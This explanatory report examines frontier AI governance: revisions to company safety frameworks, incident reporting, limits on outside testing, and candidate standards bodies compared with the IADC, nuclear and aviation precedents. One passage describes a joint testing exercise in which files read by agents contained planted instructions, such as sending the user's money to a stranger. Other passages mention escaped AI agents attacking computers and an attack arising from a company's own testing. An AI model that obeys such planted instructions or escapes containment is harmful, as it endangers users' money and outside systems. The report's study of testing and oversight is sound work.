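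It is less clear that Anthropic broke a promise. It published the new version, and METR's *Published company policies* lists every version since 2023, so anyone can compare them. A company that openly changes its own policy hasn't violated it. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which companies still pledge not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep the risks below their thresholds. Anthropic could answer that it sets those thresholds itself, and there is no independent body to settle the dispute.

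The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade after the company dropped its most demanding promise. One reason was that the framework provides for outside checks on whether Anthropic has followed its procedures and for external reviews of its risk reports.

Anthropic has published at least four further versions of the policy since February, as many as in its first two and a half years. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast. Expert bodies such as the IADC revise their guidelines too, but the IADC's members have to agree on each change, whereas a company can change its policy alone. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision improves the policy or weakens it.

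In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. They would all stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. That condition addresses the collective action problem in principle, but the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

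### Who hears about an incident

A government can't respond to an accident it hasn't heard about, and companies differ in what they have promised to report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic has a written procedure for classifying incidents, assembling a response team and meeting the legal reporting deadlines in California and the EU.

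OpenAI's answer doesn't exempt it from those deadlines, but it does mean that in places without reporting laws, a government whose citizens or computers are affected may depend on the company's goodwill to find out. Under Google DeepMind's promise, the company itself decides both whether the model is dangerous and whether telling the authorities would help.

Companies also exchange warnings. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so successfully. It did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident were involved, so outsiders can't tell whether members reported one minor flaw or a dozen serious ones.

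### What outside testers can see

Some developers let outside experts test a model before release. This gives better evidence than a questionnaire because the testers see how the model behaves instead of relying on the company's summary. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish what they find.

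A test can still be useful when the developer pays for it, just as a financial audit can be when the company pays the accountants. But accountants work to common standards and can lose their licence for a dishonest audit. AI testers have no such standards or licences, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose a different tester next time.

Timing limits what testers can prevent. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after the company had used the model widely internally. The other companies didn't say how outside testing related to internal use. A test before public release can protect customers, but it comes too late to prevent an accident while employees are using the model. The attack on Hugging Face came from a company's own testing.

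None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index assessed. Such a trial compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. That comparison is particularly relevant when a company's threshold is substantial help to an untrained person. Without a trial, the company has to infer how much the model helps people from tests the model takes alone.

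How much outside evaluators learn under the White House Joint Commitment will depend on whether they can examine models that companies use internally and whether they can publish results that those companies dislike.

### What outsiders still cannot check

The table shows who can currently check several facts about a developer. Regulators have more access than the public, but they often still start from what the company tells them.

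| Fact | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Whether the company has published a framework, and how the text has changed | Anyone |
| How a released model performs on standard safety tests | Anyone with access to the model |
| How the model performed on the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities | The company; outsiders see what it publishes, and chosen testers can run tests of their own |
| How the company used a model before release | The company; California receives summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
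| How well the company protects its model weights | The company |
| Whether managers overruled their safety staff | The company's own people |

The AI Office could in principle use its new powers to look into most of these, and Illinois's statutory audits may eventually open more records.

The last row matters because frameworks often leave the final decision to executives. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of the company's models, but leadership can override it. The reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a model's deployment without senior executives' agreement. If executives at either company rejected a warning and nothing went wrong, the public would probably never know.

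For facts like these, outsiders depend heavily on employees who are willing to talk. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed some details of theirs, and the reviewers gave credit for rules that protect reports about broken safety frameworks. They were less impressed by how companies had treated people who complained. Meta, for example, accused a former director of breaking an agreement not to disparage the company. An emergency arbitration ruling now bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The case might discourage an AI researcher from reporting an ignored threshold, even though her book is not about AI safety.

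## Which bodies could write and endorse technical standards for frontier AI?

The signatories of the Paris Declaration planned a common framework for evaluating frontier models but didn't say who would write it. Governments' AI institutes, the formal standards organisations, an association run by the developers, or a new international agency could do it. Whoever writes it would need to understand the models, have some independence from the companies, see evidence that companies now keep private, and finish before the methods were out of date. The framework would cover most leading developers only if both the United States and China accepted it.

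### Government AI institutes

The closest counterpart to the IADC is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are government institutes and offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose *Mission statement* set out plans for joint work on research, testing and guidance. The members dropped "safety" from the name after talks in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

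The network has tested models jointly three times. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. The third focused on agents, AI systems that plan and use tools by themselves, and the network published results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

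*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The Singapore strand tested two models as agents on 158 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other models judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and people then checked their verdicts. The "discrepancy rate" was the percentage of tasks on which a judge model and the human checkers disagreed.

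The researchers wanted to learn how to test agents, so they did not name the models or treat their scores as the main result. This resembles the IADC's early exchange of research. But the tools in this strand were simulations and most of the tasks came from public datasets, so the institutes needed little inside information from developers. Seah and colleagues also don't list the United States among the participants.

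The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, twenty months after its founding. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on tests that a computer can grade. It recommends that they define what they want to measure before choosing a test, compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements, and check whether leading models already score too high on the test for it to distinguish between them.

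The guidance also covers elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Two teams may get very different results from the same model if only one finds prompts that suit it. A company and an outside tester could then disagree about whether the model had crossed a threshold, so a common elicitation method would be useful even if thresholds differed between companies.

NAAIMES leaves out the tests developers most need for their own thresholds: tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and human uplift trials. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

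Members also disagree about how much evaluators should publish. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agree others should be able to repeat an evaluation, but have not agreed on what to share when the details could help someone misuse a model. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as datasets on biological or cyber weapons.

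Institutes don't earn money from the models they test, but they depend on their governments. In 2025 the US government dropped "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, redirected a related consortium of about 280 organisations towards measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments.

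Most institutes also need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. Australia's government wants a regulator that can penalise companies for refusing independent checks, which its AI Safety Institute would carry out, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. An institute with that legal backing could bring better evidence to the network than one that relies on developers' consent.

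### Feeding the formal standards bodies

Fort proposes that institutes contribute their expertise to formal standards work through different groups of countries for different subjects. The Seoul Declaration signatories could move quickly, and their values are similar enough for them to discuss safety thresholds. A group that included China would be slower but could work on less sensitive matters, such as incident response plans. A worldwide group would have the most legitimacy but, in Fort's assessment, the least expertise. It would suit subjects that benefit from wide participation, such as shared methods for studying how models work internally.

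NIST has started doing something similar in the United States. Its consortium will write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that are as complete as possible, and submit them to industry-led standards bodies.

ISO and the IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which includes both American and Chinese delegations. A standard normally goes through six stages:

1. National members vote on a proposal, and several must promise to supply experts.
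2. A working group writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment on it, usually for two to four months.
4. National bodies vote on the revised draft over twelve weeks.
5. They hold a final eight-week vote, unless the previous vote made it unnecessary.
6. ISO and the IEC publish the standard.

The process usually takes about three years, so a group that started work when companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 would publish around May 2027. An approved outside organisation can take a shorter route by submitting a finished specification directly for the twelve-week vote. The institutes' guidance could in principle be submitted this way. Fort also notes that a committee can begin revising a standard whenever it chooses, without waiting the usual five years.

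A single country cannot block a draft in SC 42, because a draft passes the main vote if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. This could make SC 42 more productive than COPUOS, where one objection is enough to block a decision. But a standard that passed over American or Chinese opposition would have little effect on developers in the opposing country unless they needed it to sell abroad.

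The existing standards contain little about frontier risks. SC 42 has published common terminology, guidance on risk management and work on the robustness of neural networks. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects problems. Auditors can certify a company against the standard, but it doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities to test for or when to stop development. Each organisation sets its own risk criteria, as under the Seoul commitments, so a company can be certified for its management process without showing that its models are safe.

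A formal standard could still have more legal effect than a guide from the institutes. Under a WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are expected to base their product rules on international standards, much as they are for food under a related agreement. Only standards from bodies open to all WTO members count, so the ten-member network would probably not qualify. It is also uncertain how far an agreement about goods would apply to AI sold as an online service.

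### The developers' planned authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people who said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

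The authority still appears to be only a plan. The September reports mention candidates for its leadership posts, but no charter, confirmed membership or published standards. Its enforcement powers were also undecided, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

Its planned work would address several of the gaps outside researchers have found. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the plan includes support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, more precise versions of companies' voluntary commitments, and accreditation for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has enough money and technical expertise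 to examine the most complex models.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American body that would test the most powerful systems before release, with most of its money coming from industry. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. But FINRA's power comes from law. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to it, and a federal agency approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI company, however, could leave the planned authority if it disliked the standards.

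The three companies had wanted federal involvement too. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Competitors have reason to be wary of the authority. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The first assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the authority could add them later if their models became capable enough. Emerging space states had a similar fear about the established powers, but the fear is more serious here because the authority's founders compete for customers with the companies they would later assess.

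### What gave nuclear inspections force

Private standards have sometimes worked in dangerous industries. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry consortia were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer, and that AI companies could contribute their expertise in a similar way. The history of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations shows that such a body may need a lot of outside help.

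American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident that March. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and rate its performance. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it discusses them with the industry's assembled chief executives. A chief executive whose plant is rated badly therefore faces colleagues who know that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

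Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made drastic changes only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. The NRC had learned that operators had slept on duty. After the shutdown order, INPO sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

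The industry's mutual insurer adds more routine pressure by requiring its members to belong to INPO and considering INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Even so, the system had failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion in time.

The planned AI authority has no comparable regulator or insurer behind it. AI developers also lose more by sharing information. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer who explained a faulty valve to another company lost no customers by doing so. An AI developer that explains how it gets the best performance from a model may be helping a direct rival. But as with the utilities, a serious accident at one AI company could bring strict rules for the rest.

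Aviation offers a partial solution for reporting incidents. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA can't punish them, so they have less reason to stay silent. The aviation regulator also usually waives penalties for workers who promptly report unintentional violations. The AI authority could receive reports in the same way, but a waiver would require a regulator that can impose penalties.

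### The case for a UN or treaty body

In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents. They considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Escaped AI agents can attack computers in any country, and most of the countries at risk have no frontier developer to regulate. An international body could give those countries a say in the rules.

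In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026), who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites aviation as a precedent. She credits the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments established by treaty in 1944, with contributing to a dramatic fall in accident rates. Better aircraft were also a major cause. Under the treaty, a country can depart from one of the organization's standards but must notify the organization of the difference.

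Finlay's immediate proposal for AI, more modest than a treaty, is to link the network of institutes to the UN's scientific panel so that more countries could help decide what to measure. The institutes would continue to supply the testing expertise, and the panel would add legitimacy. The arrangement would cost little and could begin before governments agree on an agency.

A UN agency would take much longer, and the United States and China have not joined other leaders' call to explore one. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr suggest that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU and others instead use access to their markets, admitting only models that have passed mandatory tests and independent audits. The FCC similarly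 used market access when it applied its five-year limit to foreign satellites. But a developer might keep its newest model out of the markets that require testing, and a rule about sales might not cover models that a company uses only internally.

### The trouble with nuclear analogies

Proposals for an AI agency often take the IAEA as their model, as OpenAI's leaders did in May 2023. The comparison usually refers to the IAEA's safeguards, under which inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

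Critics reply that inspectors can weigh nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb, and it designs its inspections to detect a loss of that size. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of files, and copying them removes nothing from the original. Computing thresholds such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations are the nearest equivalent, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model today may miss some later.

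Supporters of the analogy can point to the hardware. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use conspicuous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and perhaps check how long they ran, which would help to verify an agreed pause. These checks would reveal much less about whether a particular model can help with a cyberattack, which a safety standard has to measure.

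The political bargain is also hard to repeat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology and requires inspections in all of them except the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agreement on the same terms might exempt the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced developers.

The IAEA's radiation safety standards, which it bases largely on the ICRP's advice, are a better precedent for technical guidelines than its inspections are. An AI agency could similarly endorse the institutes' methods without first gaining the power to inspect data centres.

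### How far the IADC model carries over

The table compares the candidates with the IADC.

| Body | Expertise | Independence from developers | Speed | United States and China | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Strong on testing | High, but subject to government priorities | First guide in 20 months | US only | Mostly with companies' consent |
| ISO and IEC | Broad, with little so far on frontier risks | Limited, as industry leads much of the work | About three years | Both | Whatever delegates choose to share |
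| Planned Standards Authority | Potentially the strongest | Low | Launch hoped for by early 2027 | Three US companies | Potentially the best, on undecided terms |
| UN or treaty body | Would have to borrow or recruit it | High | Probably years | Both are UN members, but neither joined the call for a new institution | None without a treaty or national laws |
| IADC, for debris | The agencies' own engineers | Agencies wrote rules for their own missions | Three years | Both | Members' own data and research |

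The IADC's members could follow their own guidelines on their next launch, but the AI institutes don't build frontier models. If the institutes agree on a better test, it changes nothing at a developer until the developer or its regulator adopts it.

The IADC also excluded companies to protect its impartiality, which it could do because the agencies had enough expertise of their own. Institutes that did the same would lose their best source of information about unreleased models. The institutes could instead let companies supply evidence and comment on drafts, while government experts make the final decision.

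Frontier AI also changes much faster than the subject of the IADC's guidelines. Orbital mechanics is stable, so the formula for moving a satellite out of geostationary orbit was as sound in 2026 as in 2002. The IADC revised its guidelines four times in those years. An AI test can lose its value as soon as models score near the top or have seen the answers in training, so a list of recommended tests might need four revisions within a year or two.

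Drafters could deal with this by separating the procedure from the tests. A formal standard could specify how evaluators choose a test, elicit a model's abilities, estimate uncertainty and report the result. The institutes would keep a separate list of current tests and update it when necessary. The UN debris guidelines similarly refer readers to the latest IADC version for details. This separation would also let ISO, whose process is slower, handle the parts that need less frequent revision.

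Access is harder to arrange. Outsiders can observe an unreleased model only if the company lets them, whereas radar can track a satellite without its operator's help. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access at the same level as employees. If those evaluators may share what they learn about testing with the institutes, the network could write guidance on the subjects it has so far left out. But Anthropic made this promise on its own and has already changed a more demanding one.
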